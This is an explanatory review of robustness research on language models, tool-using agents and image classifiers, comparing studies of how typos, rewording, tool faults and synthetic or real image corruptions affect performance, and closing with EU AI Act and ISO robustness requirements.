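The two most accurate models withstand five disturbance families at every level, which fits the idea that robustness increases with ability. The other two models fit it less well, because Phi-4-mini is the weakest on clean problems but tolerates the irrelevant sentences and longer contexts that break GPT-4o mini. The samples are also small, averaging about 130 tests per family at each level, so a model near its threshold can cross it by chance.

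Most of the fall in overall accuracy at level 5 comes from the unanswerable family, whose five levels are different types of question rather than increasing strengths of one disturbance. At level 1 the problem lacks a needed fact, and all four models detected this at least 92% of the time. At level 5 the problem rests on an impossible premise, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini detected this only 7–8% of the time, usually doing the arithmetic and returning a number instead.

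Golsefid attributes the overall fall to these questions. That is plausible for o4-mini, which stayed above 78% in five families, so only impossible premises and conflicting instructions can have lowered its average to 65%. It doesn't explain the score of Phi-4-mini, which caught 47% of the impossible premises but scored 41% overall at level 5, so something else lowered its average. The curves for single families are therefore more informative than the combined one.

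### The case for robustness as a by-product

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on a task by mastering it. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets and asked each question in 24 ways, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of noise (none, replaced spaces, or random characters at both ends) and two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). They count a question as robust only if the model gives the same answer all 24 times, whether that answer is right or wrong.

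The nine models scored 95–97% on IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and were consistent on 81–94% of the reviews. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they averaged 45% and were less consistent than on any other dataset. Across all 54 pairs of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On the fitted line, a ten-point increase in performance corresponds to an increase of about 10.5 points in consistency.

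Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that very high performance on a task is a good sign that a model will answer consistently on that task. They suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately, since it should improve as models improve. They did not test closed models, typos or agents that use tools, and they warn against extending the result to adversarial attacks.

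Their own data include large exceptions. Both gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b score about 94% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but the larger model is consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. They also cite ToRR, an independent benchmark of questions about tables. Llama 3.1-8B has the highest robustness score on ToRR's financial dataset, FinQA, but gets only 4% of the questions right. ToRR measures how much a model's score on each question varies, and the scores of a model that is nearly always wrong have little room to vary.

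### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion after altering the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in about fifteen ways that should not change the answer. The table shows average accuracy on the original questions and the points lost to three of the changes, where a negative number is a gain. The second change added five quotation marks at each end of the question.

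| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | −2.1 |
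| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 | −3.2 |

Typos lower every model's accuracy. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families lose less, but clean accuracy doesn't reliably predict the loss across families. Llama 3.1-70B loses fewer points than Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3-32B's clean accuracy is 17 points higher. The loss also depends on the kind of change. Quotation marks barely affect GPT-5's accuracy, but paraphrasing lowers it more than any other model's.

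A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Any swap counts, even one between two nearly tied models, so this figure alone doesn't show that the rankings are worthless. Rank correlation measures how similar the old and new rankings are. With typos, it averaged 0.82, about what you would get by swapping the first model with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth. It was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks.

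Romanou and colleagues obtained degradation curves for Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B by increasing the number of each flaw in the input. More typos lowered accuracy across almost the whole range. Extra spaces and line breaks caused only small fluctuations, while quotation marks had little effect at first but caused sharper drops as their number grew.

They also applied changes in pairs to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to 45%, far more than either change alone, and the two changes rarely cancelled each other out. The order of the changes also mattered. In Tran's illustration, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", but joining them first gives "Helloworld".

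### Do the two findings conflict?

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Part of the link between performance and consistency is arithmetic. If a model is 99% accurate on each of 24 versions of a test, it can answer at most 24% of the questions wrong in at least one version, so it must be consistent on at least 76%. As accuracy approaches 100%, so does consistency. At lower accuracy, the two are tied much less closely, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

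Arithmetic is only part of the explanation. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors on random questions each time, it would answer only 48% of the questions correctly in all 24 versions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate a baseline of this kind for each model, and on IMDB it lies between 33% and 54%, well below the observed 81–94%. The models keep failing on the same few reviews. Their answers to hard questions vary, and some of that variation doesn't come from the wording, since a temperature above zero can change an answer even when the prompt stays the same.

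The datasets also differ greatly in difficulty. Calculations from the published scores show that about 87% of the variation in performance across the 54 pairs lies between datasets, and only 13% between models on the same dataset. The 92.4% is therefore mainly evidence that models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones. An operator usually has to choose among several models for one task, and needs to know which is steadier on that task. The same figures imply that a typical pair's consistency is about six points off the line, and the two gpt-oss models differ in consistency by 22 points at equal accuracy.

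*Brittlebench* has its own variance figure, which is just as easy to misread. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of its wording. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of $Y$ into

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{some questions are harder}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{the wording matters}}$$

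The second part makes up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are treated as upper limits because each version was run only once, so the effect of wording can't be separated from random variation between runs.

A large share doesn't mean a large loss, as two invented models with 100 questions each show.

| | Model J | Model K |
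|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 96 | 50 |
| Questions always wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Questions right in half the versions | 4 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 60% |
| Share of variance due to wording | 51% | 21% |

Wording accounts for over half of J's variance because J has almost no other source of error. K has five times as many unstable questions, but wording accounts for a much smaller share of its variance. As models master a benchmark, the share due to wording can therefore rise while the number of unstable answers falls. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for MMLU, where wording accounts for more than half of the variance.

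Mastering a task makes a model's answers steadier, but equally accurate models can still react differently to the same flaw in their input. The recommendation to test less is the weaker part of the argument, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't test typos, which hurt every model in *Brittlebench*. Accuracy on clean data also doesn't always reveal differences in robustness among image classifiers and forecasters, and nothing in these results suggests that language models are an exception.

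*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) takes a third position, attributing much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring. A scoring program that expects "B" may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote out the option instead of its letter. When another language model judged the answers by meaning, seven models appeared much less sensitive to which of twelve prompt templates was used.

In *Brittlebench*, word-level changes to the prompts of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the prompt's broken spacing into their code, which then failed to run although the logic was intact. This is still a failure for someone who wants working code, but cleaning up the prompt would probably fix it. Rigid scoring is less likely to explain why typos lower scores on multiple-choice questions, because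 a typo in the question is unlikely to change the format of the answer.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to work out what a garbled word meant. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Without written reasoning, its accuracy fell by 2.79 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. With reasoning, it fell by 2.38 points, from 93.0% to 90.6%. The 0.41-point benefit is small, but statistically significant because the number of questions was very large. GPT-5, acting as judge, also rated the reasoning as worse on disturbed questions, which may be why reasoning didn't help more.

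GPT-5.4 was less robust to typos with reasoning on than with it off. Zhu and colleagues put keyboard typos in 10% of the words and averaged accuracy over their four datasets. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning set to high, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, the largest loss of any model in that comparison, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o, an older model that was less accurate on the unaltered text, fell from 87.8% to 79.8%, a smaller loss than GPT-5.4 had in either setting.

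Larger models are modestly more robust at best. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) applied mild and strong changes to French questions, and six models lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points at the strong setting. Within both model families, the larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their answer probabilities was no more robust. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between size and robustness among small open-weight models such as Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

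### A standard catalogue of text changes

Typo tests can differ a great deal. The typo setting in *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of damage, while Zhu and colleagues never damaged more than 30% of words and used 10% for their main results. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points in the first test and GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 in the second. The tests also used different questions and typo generators, so these results can't be used to tell which model handles typos better.

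Tran proposes to fix this with a shared catalogue, released in October 2026 as free software. It defines 68 changes in 11 families, from doubled spaces and British spelling to reordered premises. Each change has a name and adjustable settings, and all except those that a language model writes have a random seed that reproduces the output exactly. Two research groups could then apply the same typos to the same questions. The catalogue marks a few changes, such as hidden instructions, as unsuitable for robustness tests because they alter the task. It doesn't arrange the changes into severity levels, so testers still have to choose and report their own.

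One disturbance replaces a word with another that people often confuse with it, such as "their" with "there". In early results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this barely affected any tested model's accuracy, but about fifty of each model's answers changed.

### Agents with unclear tasks and failing tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a flight search or a calendar. It can fail because the task was badly worded or because a tool broke. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varies both problems by level. The light wording level swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. The medium level adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. For tools, the levels set how often calls fail, and at the medium level 15–20% of them do. A program checks whether the final state is right, such as whether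 the cheapest flight is booked in Bob's name, so the agent may take any steps to reach it.

Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at the medium level. Agents using GPT-4o, which cost 82 times as much, completed 95.0% and 88.8%. The drop for Gemini is 14 runs out of 160, and the 160 runs repeat only 20 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. The higher level also adds new kinds of change as well as more change, as level 5 does with unanswerable questions, so the curve doesn't show the effect of increasing a single kind of disturbance.

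Gupta names rate limits, where a tool refuses requests because it has received too many, as the most harmful tool failure. But 75 of 80 runs succeeded with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison of agent designs is a little more informative. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 81% of the failures it met, while one that also wrote critiques of its own mistakes recovered from 67%.

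In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), the larger of two gpt-oss models kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one when tools failed. The software around the model, which decides how to handle errors, seems to have mattered more than the model's size.

The broadest evidence on recent models comes from *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026). Each test disturbed one of four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the context from earlier steps, or the descriptions of its tools. The disturbance left something out, added something irrelevant or made something wrong, which gives twelve kinds of disturbance, all at a single strength. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which has work from banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which has long tasks across several software applications.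 The table gives the clean score and the average disturbed score.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 24.0 → 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 16.0 → 8.3 |
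| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 12.0 → 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 16.0 → 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 24.0 → 18.7 |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues compared the relative losses with a general index of capability. The three highest-ranked models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the overall trend was weak, and with ten models it wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4% of its score and the other lost 47%.

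Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tie robustness to performance on the task itself rather than to general capability. The table allows a rough check of this claim too. On Toolathlon, the rank correlation between a model's clean score and the share of that score it keeps under disturbance is about 0.8, as they would predict. On APEX-Agents it is about −0.1, mainly because DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest clean score and the largest loss, while Kimi-K3 has the lowest clean score and the smallest loss. With only 25 tasks, the clean scores are imprecise, and a lucky clean score makes the loss look bigger, but luck can't plausibly explain DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 88 to 47.

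The same model can also be robust on one task and fragile on another. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which disturbs long exchanges about scientific problems, one kind of misleading input cut Claude Opus 5's score from 93.1% to 31.8% on one set of tasks, but only from 95.5% to 93.2% on another. Its high scores on both sets before the disturbance didn't protect it on the first. Misleading input is a harsher test than rewording because it pushes the model towards a wrong conclusion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that robustness generally improves with model size, but that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, and that models still differ widely in how they react to reworded instructions.

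Xu and colleagues read the 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the clean task but not the disturbed one. The agent rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on unchecked. Tests on Hunyuan-3-High suggest a similar problem. Making a tool's description false did about four times as much harm as adding or removing a tool. A missing tool produces an error that the agent can react to, but a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong.

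## Does a good score on injected disturbances predict behaviour in use?

A good score on injected disturbances only partly predicts performance in use, and how well it does so depends on the disturbance. Among models that interpret street scenes, scores in simulated snow closely track scores in real snow, but the relationship is weak for fog. Scores are also less predictive when the developers trained the model on disturbances similar to those in the test.

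### 204 image classifiers

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 ordinary ones that set the baseline, 86 that used some robustness method (such as training on altered images) and 30 that had learned from much larger image collections. Some conditions used images edited with 38 kinds of corruption or with adversarial attacks. Others used unedited images, including newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2), objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet) and neighbouring video frames.

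They then checked whether models that resisted the edits also had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond what their clean accuracy predicts. Among the models outside the ordinary group, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 for attacks.

None of the 38 corruptions consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts, even when considered separately rather than averaged. A disturbance that predicts robustness fairly well can also do little to improve it when used in training. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most on newly collected photographs, but training models on images with altered brightness or added blur did not make them much more robust on those photographs.

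Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is hard to predict from scores on injected disturbances. Among the more accurate models, the highest value was about 2 points, so there was little variation to predict. The test set also consists of ordinary photographs, where resistance to noise has no obvious use. These features can't be the whole explanation, though, because Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural test sets.

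Some models trained on more data were exceptions. A classifier trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of +2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had +1.5. But one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2, so more data alone wasn't enough. Shrinking the standard training set by as much as a factor of 32 lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.

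Transfer from edited to unedited images was clearest on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter the training images, gave an effective robustness of +11.2 points there. One adversarially trained model reached +22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart.

These results are for models and methods from 2020. CLIP models later showed much larger gains from varied training data, but Shi and colleagues found that most of this advantage disappears when the baseline accounts for the training data. Later studies also reported much higher correlations between simulated and natural robustness, partly because they measured robustness differently.

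### Real fog, night, rain and snow

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares how semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on, perform under synthetic and real disturbances. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes photographed in ordinary weather. For the synthetic disturbances, the researchers applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes test images at severity 3. For the real ones, they used ACDC, which contains similar scenes photographed in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

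The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, such as "car", it divides the area that both the model's labels and the correct labels cover by the area that either covers, then averages the results over the classes. The table shows how strongly the models' scores under simulated conditions correlate with their scores under real ones.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
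|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. That advice seems too broad given the other rows. Simulated frost, which lays a picture of ice over the image, predicted results in real fog better than simulated fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

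The comparison covers about 26 models, many of them different sizes of the same design. Chance could therefore explain the correlations for fog and night, but not the one for snow. ACDC has no severity scale, so the study can't show which level of simulated fog matches a given real fog.

### Does clean performance explain the correlation?

A correlation between raw scores can arise simply because better models do better everywhere. Suppose models' clean scores have a standard deviation of 7 points. Simulated corruption and real weather each lower the scores by an amount that varies between models with a standard deviation of 4 points, and these two losses have nothing to do with each other or with the clean score. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

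$$\frac{7^2}{7^2+4^2}=0.75$$

This is almost exactly the 0.76 in the table, even though a model's loss in the simulation gives no information about its loss in real weather.

The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which removes the part that clean performance explains. If $S$ is the simulated score, $R$ the real score and $C$ the clean score, it is

$$r_{SR\cdot C}=\frac{r_{SR}-r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}$$

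With the reported $r_{SR}$ of 0.76, the partial correlation depends on how strongly the two scores correlate with clean performance. If both correlations are 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.53, which would be good evidence of transfer. If both are 0.87, it is practically zero.

Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores without such an adjustment. A related benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), suggests that the adjustment could matter. In its tests of segmentation models on another dataset, ADE20K, models that performed better on clean images also tended to perform better on corrupted ones. The paper describes this as "some correlation" in the text but as a strong correlation in the summary table. For models that locate objects in images, it describes the link as strong.

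The simulated test is only worth running if it predicts real performance better than the clean score does, because the clean score requires no extra testing. This applies even to an operator who only wants the best model for bad weather and may not care why the scores correlate. The ACDC comparison doesn't show whether the simulated test is the better predictor.

### Which corruptions predict natural shifts best?

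Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for selections of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than ImageNet-C does. They began with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training on one also protects against the other. For corruptions 1 and 2, the overlap is

$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{0}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{0}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{0}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

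Here $R_2^{m_1}$ is the share of clean accuracy that a model trained on corruption 1 keeps under corruption 2, and the superscript 0 marks a model trained only on clean images. Suppose the model trained only on clean images keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under noise and 50% under blur. Training on noise raises these figures to 80% and 60%, and training on blur raises them to 60% and 90%. Under blur, noise training gains 10 points and blur training gains 40, a ratio of 0.25. Under noise, blur training gains 20 points and noise training gains 40, a ratio of 0.50. The overlap is the average of the two ratios, about 0.38.

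Grouping corruptions with similar patterns of overlap produced six categories. Five are easy to describe: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. To check the grouping, the researchers measured how many points of accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between these losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for corruptions in different ones.

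They then drew 1,000 random selections of each type in the table and correlated the models' losses on each selection with their losses on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

| Selection | Number of corruptions | Average correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 from each | 6 | 0.716 |
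| 4 categories, 3 from each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Among selections with the same number of corruptions, those that cover more categories predict natural losses better. Six corruptions from six categories do slightly better than the fifteen in ImageNet-C, seven of which are kinds of noise or blur. Selections also predict better when their corruptions are spread evenly across categories. When the researchers made selections of twelve corruptions increasingly uneven, without dropping any category, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

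The improvement over ImageNet-C is small, and 21 models are too few to estimate it precisely. At that sample size, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The consistent order of the rows is stronger evidence than any single difference. A tester who can include only a few disturbances should choose ones of different kinds.

ImageNetV2 was an exception, as ImageNet-C predicted losses there with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the largest balanced selections. Laugros and colleagues do not settle on a reason. The 0.86 is also far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions on the same natural test set.

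Clean accuracy probably explains much of both differences. Laugros and colleagues measure robustness as the number of points lost, which is a fair comparison only if the models have similar clean accuracy. They report that theirs do, but the set runs from the small ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on Instagram images, and such models usually differ by ten points or more on clean images. On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy almost completely determines how many points an ordinary model loses, so any score that follows clean accuracy will seem to predict that loss. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy before computing their correlation.

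### When training resembles the test

Developers usually avoid training on the exact corruptions in a benchmark, but training on similar ones can raise the score just as well. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained models on altered copies of small photographs and tested them on motion blur. None of the alterations was a blur, but shifting, shearing and rotating the images reduced the errors considerably, while changing their colours did not. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each photograph, and overlaid copies of a shifted photograph look much like motion blur.

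To measure such resemblance, they recorded how each alteration changes a network's internal representation of images. If $f(a)$ is the average change that a training alteration $a$ causes and $\bar f(c)$ is the average for corruption $c$, the distance from a set of alterations $A$ to the corruption is

$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\ \lVert f(a)-\bar f(c)\rVert$$

Only the training alteration closest to the test corruption matters, because a few similar examples are enough to keep errors low. Mintun and colleagues trained models on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of noise. Errors on noisy test images stayed low until almost no noise was left in the mixture. Across 512 combinations of alterations, models tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when the closest alteration was more similar to it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above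 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

They then built a second set of ten corruptions that are as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible, including ripples of light, sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 makes about the same number of errors on both sets. The gain in the table is the reduction in error compared with that ResNet-50.

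| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set | Gain on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which combines many kinds of alteration, score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar set, Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half.

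Five models that don't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline on the dissimilar set, and three of them did better on it, so that set isn't simply harder for robust models. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat disturbances like data, tuning their methods on some kinds and keeping other, dissimilar kinds for the final test. SensorFault-Bench similarly uses different faults for training and scoring.

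They also suggest why studies of natural shifts disagree. Simulated corruptions may predict a natural shift only when the two change images in similar ways. That would fit DeepAugment's transfer to ImageNet-R but not to ImageNetV2. They did not test this explanation on natural images, and the ACDC results show that how similar two changes look to a person is an unreliable guide to whether one predicts the other.

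### Models trained on images from the web

Models now often learn from collections of hundreds of millions of web images, in which blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images in one such collection, LAION-400M, that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. On a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, ImageNet-C scored about 40 against LAION, and their new test set, LAION-C, scored about 70.

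LAION-C uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as building a picture from small unrelated photographs or breaking it into bent vertical lines. Modern models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off at a high value, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely. Li and colleagues take the difficulty of LAION-C as further evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar. Difficulty is weaker evidence than the measured distance, because a distortion can also be hard simply by hiding more of the object, and they tuned the strongest level to be near the limit of what people or models can recognise.

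Training on a test's distortions can raise a model's score substantially, even if the model never sees the test photographs. A large vision model averaged 57% on LAION-C. After further training on other photographs with the same six distortions, it averaged 88%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed above 99%. The purpose of the experiment was to check that the distorted images were still recognisable.

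Familiarity with the test corruptions doesn't explain all of the recent progress. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the LAION-C distortions, which the models had probably never been trained on. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become better at handling unexpected input.

Comparisons between real and computer-generated training images also suggest that models learn to tolerate disturbances by training on flawed images. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared a CLIP model trained on 400 million real images with one trained on 371 million generated images. Under ten corruptions, the model trained on real images kept 67% of its clean accuracy and the other kept 43%. The model trained on real images was also more accurate on clean images, which gives it an advantage when robustness is measured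 as a share of clean accuracy.

Another of their results removes that advantage. A CLIP model trained on only 64 million real images and the one trained on 371 million generated images both had 55% accuracy on clean images. Under corruption, the model trained on real images kept 44% of that accuracy, and the other kept 31%. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise, blur and compression already present in real photographs. They did not separate this cause from other differences between real and generated images. However, models trained on a mixture of the two were as robust as those trained only on real images, which fits the finding that a small share of flawed examples is enough.

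For an operator with blurry cameras, a model trained on blurry images from the web is just as useful as one trained without them, because both tolerate blur. But the operator can't infer from the first model's result that it will also handle something new, such as a cracked lens.

### Checking a pass against recorded faults

Passing a graded disturbance test is evidence that the model tolerates the tested disturbances, within the tested range and on data like the test data. The result doesn't cover other disturbances, such as raindrops when the test used only speckle, or untested combinations.

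An operator can check whether results on simulated faults hold for real faults in the same system. Maintenance logs may show when a sensor drifted or froze. The operator runs several models on data from those periods, runs them again on data from clean periods with simulated versions of the same faults added, and compares the rankings.

The table does this for five invented temperature forecasters and a drifting thermometer. The figures are mean squared errors, with each model's rank in brackets.

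| Model | Clean data | Simulated drift | Recorded drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.0 (1) | 2.6 (5) | 3.0 (5) |
| M | 1.1 (2) | 1.5 (1) | 1.8 (1) |
| N | 1.2 (3) | 1.9 (3) | 2.0 (2) |
| P | 1.4 (4) | 1.7 (2) | 2.1 (3) |
| Q | 1.6 (5) | 2.2 (4) | 2.7 (4) |

The rank correlation between the models' scores under simulated drift and under recorded drift is 0.9. The correlation between their clean scores and their scores under recorded drift is 0, so in this case the simulation predicts a ranking that the clean score doesn't. With five models, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, so more models would make the check more convincing.

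The rankings agree, but every model's error is 5% to 24% higher on the recorded fault. The simulation is therefore good enough for choosing a model, but it underestimates the model's error. The operator could increase the simulated drift until the errors match, then check the new setting on a recorded fault not used in the adjustment.

The hardest part is finding correct values to compare the model's forecasts with. If the faulty thermometer also supplies the temperature that the model has to forecast, the record contains no correct value. A second thermometer solves this, and so can a corrected copy of the data, such as the research database that Ötles and colleagues used for their hospital model.

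Logs also omit faults that nobody noticed, and a slowly drifting sensor may go unnoticed for months. They may contain too few severe faults to rank the models with any confidence. The forecasting results in the earlier sections come from simulated faults, so how well those rankings hold for recorded faults is still unknown. The ACDC study is the closest equivalent for cameras, and its mixed results are a good reason to check each fault separately.

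### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

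These duties do not apply yet. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that a 2026 amendment postponed them. The Official Journal of the European Union published the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July. The amended *Article 113* applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

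Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets resilience to faults as a goal but does not specify which disturbances to test, at what severity, or what score counts as a pass. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the Act's legal terms and those of machine-learning research. They want future standards and benchmarks to close that gap.

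The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks, but its first two parts do not prescribe graded tests either. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods and, as a technical report, sets no requirements. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. Such a proof rules out exceptions inside the range, which a test on samples cannot do, but someone still has to decide which range is realistic. A provider who wants to use a graded test as evidence of robustness under Article 15 therefore has to choose and justify the faults, the severity levels and the acceptable loss.
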